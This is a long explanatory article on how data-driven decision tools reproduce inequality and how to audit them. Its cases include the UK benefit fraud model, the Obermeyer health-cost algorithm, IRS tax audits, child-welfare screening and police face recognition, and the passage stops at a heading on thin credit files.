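# How Data-Driven Decision Tools Reproduce Inequality, and How to Find and Correct It

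## What decision tools do and how inequality can enter them

A decision tool is any rule, score or model that sorts people for a decision. Employers use such tools to choose whom to interview, lenders to approve or refuse loans, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, and public agencies to decide which benefit claims need further review. Some are points systems that fit on one page. Others are statistical models fitted to many past cases, or large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Any of them can leave one group worse off than another, even when nobody intended it. Researchers usually call the problem algorithmic bias, although much of it comes from the records, goals and office routines around the algorithm.

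### The parts of a tool

A score that Dutch authorities used to look for misuse of student grants shows how simple a tool can be. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) gives the formula:

risk score = R1 × (R2 + R3)

R1 depends on the type of education: 1.2 for the two lower levels of vocational school, 1.1 for the two upper levels, and 1.0 for higher professional education. R2 depends on the combination of the student's age and distance from the parental home, and R3 depends on age. A score of 80 or more meant "very high risk", and 60 to 79 meant "high risk". Suppose two students differ only in their type of education, and R2 + R3 is 70 for both. The one in higher professional education scores 70 (1.0 × 70) and counts as high risk, while the one in lower vocational school scores 84 (1.2 × 70) and counts as very high risk.

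Many newer tools derive their weights from past records instead. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs one for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment may ask for an advance, and the model checks these requests for signs of fraud. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, says in *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* that the model started in May 2022. Before then, every claimant had to attend a face-to-face appointment to get an advance.

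The department describes the parts in a public transparency record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*. The past records are the outcomes of earlier requests. They supply the target (also called the label), which is the recorded outcome that the model has to predict. The inputs, or features, are pieces of information about each claim. The model uses them to calculate a score, which is the estimated probability that the request is fraudulent. DWP staff review claims that score above a cut-off, according to *Counsel*, a magazine for barristers. This review is the action that follows from the score, and in it an employee looks at the evidence and approves or declines the advance. The employee sees no risk rating and does not know that the model sent the case, and DWP mixes in control cases that the model did not rate as risky.

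People made a choice at each of these points, and outsiders can see only some of those choices. DWP withheld the description of its training data, the model's architecture and the scale of its use, citing an exemption in freedom-of-information law.

### Counting the errors

Anyone who judges a tool needs a few basic rates. The counts below are invented, for a tool that scores 1,000 benefit claims.

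| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of people who have the outcome, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The selection rate is the share whom the tool flags, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. A false positive is an honest claim that the tool flags. There are 70 of these among 950 honest claims, so the false positive rate is about 7%. A false negative is a fraudulent claim that the tool misses. There are 20 of these among 50 fraudulent claims, so the false negative rate is 40%. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, here 30 in 100, or 30%.

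The same 70 people therefore make up only 7% of honest claimants but 70% of the people flagged. An agency can accurately cite the first figure in the tool's defense, and a critic can accurately reply with the second. Honest claims far outnumber fraudulent ones, so even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than correct flags.

DWP's published figures show why the choice of rate matters. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP's fairness assessment for the year to March 2025, reports that flagged requests were fraudulent 2.9 times as often as requests in a random sample. DWP built that sample by combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". This cannot mean half and half, because half the sample would then have the same fraud rate as the flagged requests and the ratio could never exceed 2. Presumably DWP drew the same fraction of each group. The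 ratio does not reveal the model's precision, the share of flagged requests that are fraudulent, because it could be 2.9 whether that share was 6% or 60%. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, DWP said that staff had rejected around 7,000 flagged requests over three years, with direct savings of less than £5.0 million. Nobody outside the department can calculate the precision from those figures either without knowing how many flagged requests staff approved.

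The assessment compares groups by selection rate (how often claimants are flagged) and precision (how often staff uphold the flags). Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.80 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44, but staff upheld flags on the older group only 0.58 times as often. Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely to be flagged as UK nationals, and staff upheld flags on non-UK nationals 0.97 times as often, a difference that chance could explain. Despite the similar precision, for every hundred requests from each group, staff checked and then approved more than twice as many from non-UK nationals as from UK nationals.

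DWP concluded that discrimination was a minimal concern and kept the model running, though it promised to retrain it to reduce the gaps by age and nationality. Its case rests partly on a wrong flag doing little harm, since the median delay was one day when staff approved a flagged request. A day matters to someone with no money for food, but losing a benefit is much worse. The figures depend on staff judgement, because DWP counts a flag as correct whenever an employee refuses the payment.

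### Repeating, enlarging and creating exclusion

A tool can repeat past discrimination. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), submitted to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, explains that if an employer has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically black colleges, a model fitted to those decisions may reject them too. A tool can also apply discrimination at greater scale. *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*, by Lighthouse Reports, found that a number of Dutch municipalities kept using a fraud scorecard's calculations after it was withdrawn nationally in 2020. Any skew in the scorecard's points therefore affected claimants in all of those places. Finally, a tool can create an exclusion that did not exist before. An employer that never cared where applicants lived may start to reject those with long commutes once a model shows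 that such people tend to quit sooner.

One tool can do more than one of these things. In 2017 the city of Rotterdam began using a model, built by the consulting firm Accenture, that gave a fraud risk score to everyone on welfare, some 30,000 people a year. According to an account on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website, Accenture trained the model on people the city had already investigated, and its inputs included age, gender and Dutch language ability. If earlier investigators had looked harder at one group, the model could repeat that pattern across the whole caseload. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* found that the city had investigated thousands of high-scoring recipients since 2018, and that hundreds had lost their benefits.

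### Discrimination with and without intent

Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, a trait such as race, sex, age or disability for which the law restricts unequal treatment. An employer who sets software to reject every applicant over 50 discriminates directly. The question of direct discrimination can also arise when a tool's variables include a protected characteristic. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) describes an algorithm examined at Austria's public employment service that sorted unemployed people into three tiers, using variables that included gender and care obligations.

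Disparate impact is the unequal effect of a neutral-looking practice on protected groups. The nearest European term is indirect discrimination. For example, a minimum height for a desk job excludes more women than men, although the rule mentions neither. Such an effect can be unlawful without proof that anyone meant harm, but an organisation may be able to justify the practice. Most disputes about decision tools concern disparate impact.

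The nationality gap in the British model shows why. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which watches over the rights of European citizens living in the UK, asked DWP whether the model used nationality. In IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the authority reports that it saw confidential material and came away assured that "nationality, or similar" was not a risk factor. It took no further action. That assurance and the 2.27 ratio can both be true. Other details of a claim can differ between nationals and non-nationals, and a model that uses those details will flag the groups at different rates without any field for nationality. An input that carries information about a protected characteristic in this way is a proxy. The IMA's finding makes direct discrimination by the model less likely, then, but leaves the cause of the gap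 unexplained. (DWP treats nationality as unprotected under the Equality Act 2010. The Act's own definition of race includes it.)

### From redlining to data mining

The same problem arose in American lending long before machine learning. Redlining, the practice of withholding loans and insurance from neighbourhoods with many Black or immigrant residents, is named after maps that colour-coded neighbourhoods by lending risk. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency founded in 1933 to refinance mortgages, made such maps, and its appraisers considered an area's racial, ethnic and immigrant make-up as well as the condition of its housing. Banks certainly refused credit by neighbourhood, but historians dispute how much private lenders relied on the agency's maps.

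Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, and over the following decades lenders came to rely on credit scores, which rate a person's own history of borrowing and repayment. This was better than judging people by where they lived, and it depended less on a loan officer's mood. But families whom banks had turned away for a generation had less history to score, and critics still say the scoring systems are racially biased.

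In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum sorted such problems by origin. Pre-existing bias enters a system from social institutions and practices. Technical bias arises from the limits of the technology, for example when a designer has to reduce a person's circumstances to a few data fields. Emergent bias appears only once a system is in use, often because the users or the circumstances have changed since it was designed. DWP's results may include an example of emergent bias. The model flagged claimants aged 66 and over 49 times as often as those aged 35 to 44. These older claimants make up only about 0.1% of the Universal Credit data, because they qualify only through a younger partner or a transfer from the older tax credits system. DWP gives no cause and warns that the sample is small, but a model fitted mostly to younger claimants could easily misclassify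 them.

Barocas and Selbst gave the most influential account of how inequality enters systems fitted to data. They set it out for a legal audience in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) and explained the steps in plain terms in earlier testimony. An employer who wants "good" employees must first define "good" by something measurable, such as sales or length of service, and each definition may favour different groups. The software then generalises from examples, which may reflect the prejudice of earlier managers, such as poor ratings for disabled staff who did the job as well as others. The examples may also include too few people from some groups. If the few older employees who excel at a job have different backgrounds from the many younger ones who do, the model will mostly favour people with the younger employees' backgrounds.

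Data that lack detail can also put protected groups at a disadvantage. An employer who relies on a university's reputation will overlook able people who never attended a famous one, and such people are more common in some protected groups. More detailed information might reveal their ability, but it costs money to collect, whereas the name of a university is free. Proxies, which are useful predictors that also indicate membership in a protected group, are harder to deal with. Evolv, a company that predicted which workers would quit, found that the distance between home and work was one of its best predictors. It knew that distance could also indicate race, because American cities are racially segregated, so it dropped the measure, but other companies kept it.

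Barocas and Selbst divide these failures into models that are "not good enough" and models that are "too good". A model that misjudges older workers for lack of examples is inaccurate, and in principle better data would make it both fairer and more useful. Commuting distance, by contrast, does predict who quits, so removing it makes the employer's model less accurate, and no statistical test can settle how much accuracy to give up for fairness. Barocas and Selbst add that an employer could also use a proxy on purpose to hide a prejudice, but they worry less about this because intentional discrimination is already hard enough to prove without employers paying to disguise it. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise traces much of the harm to what designers fail to notice, errors of omission that she calls "innocent by nature".

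### Compared with what?

Human decision makers also discriminate, as decades of field experiments with recruiters have shown. Barocas and Selbst warn about the risks of data mining, but accept that it could reduce discrimination by basing decisions on firmer evidence and leaving less room for individual prejudice. Judging whether a tool made inequality worse therefore requires comparing the gap in its results with the gap in human decisions.

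A model can look better or worse depending on what it is compared with. Random checks would select every group of British claimants at about the same rate, so the model looks unequal by comparison, although it finds more fraud per check. The old rule required everyone to attend an appointment, and the model spares many honest people that burden. The most natural comparison might be with staff who pick out suspicious requests by their own judgement, but DWP's assessment contains no figures for that.

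### An order for the examination

The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) begins with the state of society and moves on to measurement, the model, the action taken and the feedback that follows. An examiner can follow much the same order. The examiner starts with the target, because good data cannot fix a tool that predicts the wrong thing, then checks the records, including who is missing from them, and then the inputs and their proxies. Gaps between groups are easier to interpret after these checks, because every error rate is calculated as if the recorded outcome were true. A language model may have no fixed list of inputs to inspect, so the examiner has to test it from outside, using applications that differ only in a name or a similar cue. The examiner then checks what staff do with the output and what happens to people the tool wrongly flags.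 All of this should come before correcting and retesting the tool, challenging it in law, or asking whether the organisation should use it at all.

In practice, the order often depends on what evaluators can access. *Applied and Filtered* finds comparatively few independent evaluations of tools that public agencies use. Research on Germany's employment service, for instance, used real administrative data but models that the service had never deployed. An outsider examining the British advances model today would have the group ratios and a description of the staff review, but would have to ask DWP for nearly everything that comes before them.

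## Checking what the tool is asked to predict

Organisations want to know things their records seldom contain. A hospital wants to know who is ill, a medical school who will make a good doctor, and a court who will commit another crime. No database has a column for any of these, so the designer picks an existing column and trains the tool to predict that instead.

Some substitute targets are past human decisions, such as a panel's choice of whom to interview. Others are outcomes an institution recorded, such as medical bills or arrests, and these mislead when the institution treats groups differently. In both cases, a tool can predict its target well and still sort people unfairly, because the usual accuracy tests compare the score with the target, not with what the target stands in for. Researchers call the resulting error "label bias".

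### A program that copied a selection panel

*A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, British Medical Journal, 1988) describes a program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London used to choose which applicants to interview. The school had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places in the 1980s. Dr Franglen, a member of staff, wrote the program to reduce the work of selection, and the school hoped it would also make the choices more consistent. Franglen analysed how staff made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

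The national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from racial minorities had a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record. In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Dr A. Burke and Dr J. Collier, reported this to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

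The commission did not serve a formal notice on the school, which cooperated and offered places to three applicants it had turned down. It criticised the staff because many did not know what the program contained and those who knew had not reported the bias. It recommended that everyone involved in selection find out what such a program contains, and that the application form ask about racial origin so that schools could compare their applicants with the students they admitted. Decades later, Collier (2020) recalled in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* that most colleagues had ostracised him and that he was told he had forfeited any chance of becoming a professor.

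Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program introduced no new bias and only reflected what was already in the system. That is the problem with using past decisions as a target. The school judged the program by how often it agreed with the panel, so a version without the panel's prejudice would have agreed less often and looked worse. More data would not have helped, because further years of gradings would have contained the same prejudice.

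### Cost as a substitute for illness

Medical cost can be a poor target for prediction, even if it looks safer than a panel's opinion, because the same illness can produce different bills. Suppose a hospital offers extra care to patients whose predicted cost is at least 10,000. Care for one group costs 1,000 per unit of need. A second group finds it harder to see a doctor, so its care costs only 700 per unit. The first group reaches the cut-off at 10 units of need (10,000 ÷ 1,000), and the second at about 14.3 (10,000 ÷ 700). Even if the tool predicts every cost correctly, a patient with 12 units of need qualifies in the first group, at a cost of 12,000, but not in the second, at 8,400.

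*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes this pattern in a commercial tool that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools like this score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers obtained the 2013–2015 scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital, along with their bills, diagnoses and laboratory results. Outsiders rarely get such access, and it allowed the researchers to show that the tool went wrong and explain why.

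The tool used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their predicted costs were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Black and White patients with the same score went on to have nearly the same costs. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An examiner who checked only cost predictions would have passed the tool. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol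 and anaemia at a given score.

The explanation was that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery in hospital and fewer specialist visits, but more of their spending went on emergency care and dialysis. Lack of insurance cannot explain the difference, because all the patients were insured. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport and time off work, and to mistrust and discrimination in the doctor's office. They cite an experiment in which Black patients took up more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them to a Black doctor.

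Diagnoses are an imperfect measure too, because people who never see a doctor don't get diagnosed. If illness goes undiagnosed more often in Black patients, the real gap was wider than 26.3%.

To test the remedy, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, again without race, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

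| Target | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. The group then accounted for less of the total spending, which matters to a hospital that mainly wants to save money. Saving money was a defensible aim, and the whole industry used cost in this way. However, Obermeyer and colleagues point out that care management does not reduce costs overall. It works mostly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, so avoidable cost or illness fits its purpose better.

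By the paper's best-known estimate, removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This estimate comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The simulation used patients' actual health, which isn't available when a model makes its predictions, so 46.5% measures the size of the problem. The 26.7% figure is a better guide to what a new target can achieve.

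The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Replacing cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was a test on existing records, and at publication the researchers and the manufacturer were still working towards a version for hospitals, so the 84% does not measure how many more Black patients received care.

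### Which tax errors to look for

In the hospital example, cost was a poor measure of illness. A tool can also measure something real that is only part of what matters. Its owner's choice of which part to measure can then determine which group bears the burden. American tax audits are an example. The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) supports low- and moderate-income workers, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can pay it as a refund. The rules on who may claim a child are complicated, and many claimants get them wrong.

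Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the tax year 2014. The IRS does not record race, so they inferred it from names and neighbourhoods and reported their results as ranges. They estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, and the IRS audits EITC claimants more often, but this does not fully explain the gap, because the ratio among claimants alone was still 2.9 to 4.4.

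Ordinary audits reveal errors only on the returns that the IRS picked, so the researchers used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, which the IRS carries out for research. They ranked the EITC claimants in this sample by different objectives and selected the top 1.45% of each ranking, which is about the IRS's actual audit rate for claimants.

| How the IRS selects EITC claimants | Audit rate, Black | Audit rate, non-Black |
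|---|---|---|
| Actual practice, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Simulation: predicted overclaiming of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Simulation: actual overclaiming of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Simulation: predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Simulation: actual total underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Whether the model selects Black or non-Black claimants more often depends on what it is asked to find. Government documents describe the main EITC audit programme as a search for people who claim credits they do not qualify for. A simulated model with that aim came close to the real audit rates. When the aim was to find the most unpaid tax from any source, the model selected non-Black claimants more often.

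The reason is that the two groups tend to make different kinds of errors. Audits that look for wrongly claimed credits mostly find mistakes about children, which Black claimants make more often (on an estimated 26.6% of returns, against 16.3% for other claimants). Family structure probably contributes, because the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even when they help to support that child. But the largest amounts of unpaid tax come from people, disproportionately non-Black, who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit. Because the credit has a maximum value, a tool that counts only overclaimed credits gives this group lower priority.

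The choice of objective explains only part of the gap. A tool that detected credit errors perfectly would still have produced a gap of 1.08 percentage points, compared with the actual 1.96. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that prediction errors, which differ by race, account for some of the rest.

The practical argument for the old objective is that its audits cost less. The IRS can check most credit claims by post, at an average cost of $23.09 per return, whereas auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs $369.70. Switching to total underreported tax would raise such returns from 3% to 93% of audits. Elzayn and colleagues calculate that the additional tax found would far exceed the additional cost, but the IRS would probably have to do fewer EITC audits in the short term because it has a limited number of trained examiners.

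The IRS also measured success in a way that could mislead it. It tries to keep down its "no-change rate", the share of audits that produce no additional revenue. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by Congress's auditor, found that the IRS counts an audit as a "change" when the taxpayer doesn't reply. The IRS can therefore record an unanswered letter as a detected error. Because it uses past results to plan new audits, it may then target people who are less likely to reply. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers are less likely to respond.

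Predicting whether a tax return contains an error is also different from predicting how much money is at stake. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) notes that the IRS has historically selected audits with a classifier, a model that sorts returns into categories, here by whether the taxpayer misreported. Such a model can rank a small but likely error above a much larger, less certain one. Elzayn and colleagues found no sign that using a classifier substantially drives the racial gap in EITC audits, so it matters less to that gap than the focus on credits does.

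### What the tax agency changed

In September 2023 the IRS (2023) told the Senate Finance Committee's chairman that its own work had confirmed the study's general findings. It promised far fewer audits by mail of refundable credits, and had already changed how its risk scores used information about where children live. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's report *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (TIGTA, 2025) found that the division responsible started 86,521 EITC audits in fiscal year 2024, down from 183,607 the year before.

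That 53% cut spares many Black taxpayers an audit and should narrow the overall gap, but it does not by itself change which EITC claimants the IRS picks. The agency also planned two pilots. One uses machine learning to find people who do not qualify for their credits, so it may only get better at predicting the old target. The other looks for errors in business expenses, which is closer to what Elzayn and colleagues proposed. When TIGTA reported in May 2025, neither pilot had results and the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity, though it agreed to define one.

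Pressure to keep checking credits has grown since then. The share of refundable tax credits that the IRS paid out improperly rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5%, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025 (Cohn, 2026, *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*). The agency has also lost thousands of auditors and other staff, and its audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025 (CBS News, *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*). Audits of business income need experienced examiners, who are now scarcer. In September 2026, *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reported that audits still fell overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers.

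### Re-arrest as a substitute for crime

Courts in parts of the United States use risk scores, such as COMPAS, to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Nobody has a record of every offence, so developers and researchers generally rely on new arrests or charges. But a re-arrest usually requires that someone commits an offence and that police detect it. Obermeyer and colleagues note that policing algorithms predict measured crime, which partly reflects closer scrutiny of some groups.

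Suppose that 400 people in each of two groups of 1,000 released prisoners commit a new offence. Police patrol one group's neighbourhoods heavily and arrest half of the offenders there, or 200 people. They arrest 30% of the offenders in the other group, or 120 people. An accurate model of re-arrest will predict an average risk of 20% in the heavily policed group and 12% in the other, although the two groups offended equally. The same arrest records could also arise if the heavily policed group had offended more. The dispute persists because arrest data alone cannot separate differences in behaviour from differences in policing.

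Some versions of the target are better than others. Arrests for drug possession depend heavily on where officers search, whereas police more often learn of violent crimes from victims. A model that predicts re-arrest for violence should therefore be less distorted by uneven patrols, though it has fewer cases to learn from. Using convictions instead of arrests excludes some mistaken arrests, but convictions also depend on the decisions of prosecutors and courts, which may be biased too.

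### Questions that expose a bad target

An examiner can discover a good deal about a target before seeing any code.

- **Which field in the records does the tool predict?** "Risk" and "need" are not answers. The hospital tool's prediction of health needs was a prediction of spending.
- **What had to happen before the outcome entered the records?** A medical bill requires an appointment and a doctor who orders treatment. If one group gets past either step less often, the records will understate its need.
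- **Do people with the same score look alike on another measure?** This check exposed the hospital tool. It requires a second measure and some way to tell the groups apart, and the second measure should not come from the same decisions as the target.
- **Who would the tool select if it predicted something else that the organisation could equally defend?** If the list of people changes a great deal and the tool works about as well, the organisation has made a policy choice and ought to justify it.

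Sometimes every available target is poor. The hospital had diagnoses and laboratory results, and the IRS had random audits, but a court cannot investigate a random sample of released prisoners for undetected crimes. Victim surveys help estimate how much crime occurs, but they don't identify who committed it. A medical school has a similar problem, because it can follow the careers of the students it admitted but cannot see how the applicants it rejected would have done. An organisation in this position can pay to collect data on a better outcome, or use the poor target and describe it accurately. A court that relies on a re-arrest score should at least call it the chance of another arrest, and let the defence argue about what an arrest proves.

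## Checking whose records the data holds and whose are missing

Even with a sound target, a tool can learn only from the people whose records an organisation holds. Some groups leave far more records than others who live in much the same way. Some hardly appear, and some appear in too little detail to tell one person from another. Organisations may also record an outcome such as fraud or repayment only after deciding to investigate a person or lend to them. Collecting more data fixes some of these problems and makes others worse, so an examiner needs to know which ones are present.

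### Families with long public records

When someone phones Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to report that a child may be neglected, a call screener decides whether the county will investigate. Since 2016, the screener has seen a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool is designed to predict whether a judge will order the child removed from home within two years of the report, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, notes that the tool is not used for reports of abuse or severe neglect, which the county must investigate.

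The score draws on a county database that held more than 640 million records on about a million people when the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) described it. The records came from 29 areas of public service, including benefits, mental health care, drug treatment, child welfare and the jail.

The political scientist Virginia Eubanks criticised this choice of records in her book *Automating Inequality*. The tool can use records of a parent's addiction treatment at a public clinic, but it has none for a parent who pays for private treatment. Two families with the same troubles can therefore get different scores because one is poorer. Eubanks called this poverty profiling. The county said that key parts of a book excerpt in *Wired* were inaccurate, and Eubanks (2018) published a response.

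The county's main defence of the tool is its accuracy. Screeners could already look up these records, but struggled to make sense of them all during a call. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, cites an independent ethical analysis by Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, who judged the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches.

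That does not fully answer Eubanks. A judge can remove a child only if the agency brings a case, and the agency sees more of families who use public services. A long record could therefore predict removal partly because officials were watching. A better test compares the score with something the agency does not control. Vaithianathan and colleagues, who included the tool's developers, published such a comparison in *JAMA Pediatrics* in 2020. They found that high-scoring children had more hospital visits for injuries than low-scoring ones, so the score evidently picks up some real danger. But the comparison cannot show whether an equally endangered child from a family with private doctors would have scored as high.

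Later studies looked mostly at race. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found that the tool alone would have produced a wider racial gap in investigations than the screeners did. In the team's original analysis, the gap between Black and White children was 20 percentage points for the tool alone and 9 for the screeners. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found no sign that screeners' willingness to follow the score made racial gaps worse. It also raised Eubanks's concern that relying on the tool could disadvantage people who had sought government help in the past.

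*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with another child-protection score, offers more favourable evidence. Giving workers access to the score reduced racial gaps in investigations of low-risk children, though the estimates were imprecise. However, the researchers used the same score to decide which children were low-risk. If long public records inflate some families' scores, their children drop out of the low-risk group, and the comparison leaves out the children Eubanks was worried about.

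The ACLU's audit found a similar problem with disability. According to the ACLU of Florida, the tool could label households as higher risk when a disabled person lived there, and other designs might have been less discriminatory with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The county did not reply when the auditors asked for comments on their paper. Families cannot easily object themselves, because neither they nor their lawyers are allowed to see the scores, according to an Associated Press investigation on the Pulitzer Center's website.

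### Faces missing from the photographs

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) drew wide attention to under-recording. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified a person's sex from a photograph. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries and labelled each person by skin type. The products misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

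The old test sets had hidden the high error rate for darker-skinned women. If these women make up 5% of a test set, even an error rate of 34.7% for them adds less than two percentage points to the overall error rate.

Police use face recognition to identify people, which is a different task from guessing their sex. The software compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database and returns the people whose faces score above a chosen threshold of similarity. A false positive occurs when the person is not in the database and the software returns someone else. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100.

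The best recent algorithms do much better, but the choice of threshold still matters. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested the Cognitec software that British police use to search their national database (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). It photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody images, with equal numbers from each combination of sex and three ethnic groups. This table gives the results at four thresholds.

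| Threshold | People in the database whom the software found | False positives, all | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black women was about 25 times the rate for Black men, so reporting results by race alone would have hidden much of the problem. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so their false positive rate of 9.9% is imprecise, and the plausible range is roughly 5% to 15%. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false positive but also lost some correct matches, especially for Black people. At that threshold, the software found 86.9% of Black volunteers, compared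 with 91.3% of White and 97.9% of Asian volunteers.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test says that, at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the table, a rate that high corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer suspects.

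False positives pose the greatest risk to people already in the database, because they may become suspects. The laboratory calculated who would be wrongly matched if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. Black women accounted for about 1% of those arrests, but at a threshold of 0.70 they would make up 9% of the people whom the software wrongly returned as its best match.

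A group can be harmed by having too many faces in the database as well as too few in the training photographs, because each additional face is another chance of a false match. In one example from NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, East Asian women had about 200 times the false positive rate of Eastern European women. The database contained 3.4 times as many East Asian women (94,115 against 27,994), which could explain only a small part of that gap. In another example, West African women had about 19 times the European rate, although the database held fewer than half as many of them. NIST also gives an example where the gap is at most threefold, so a buyer can avoid the worst algorithms.

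Britain has bought a replacement algorithm. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that, within one range of thresholds, the software found every one of the same volunteers who was in the database and wrongly matched nobody, in any group. Gaps between groups reappeared outside that range. At a much stricter threshold, the software found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women.

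A perfect score on a few thousand test searches does not guarantee perfect results in police work. The volunteers' photographs were mostly clear, whereas police often start with a frame from a security camera. Police also make around 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million images, a database about 100 times larger than the one in the test. Results for live systems, which scan passers-by, also hold only under certain conditions. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no statistically significant group differences at two of the three thresholds the laboratory considered.

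Gaps between demographic groups persist in NIST's latest tests of software that compares one photograph with another, according to Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026). In November 2026 British police inspectors found that the algorithm in use was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some officers had uploaded blurred pictures or pictures of several people. Police had also kept custody images that they should have deleted, which leaves the people in them exposed to false matches. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests tied to misidentification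 as of March 2026.

### Thin credit files

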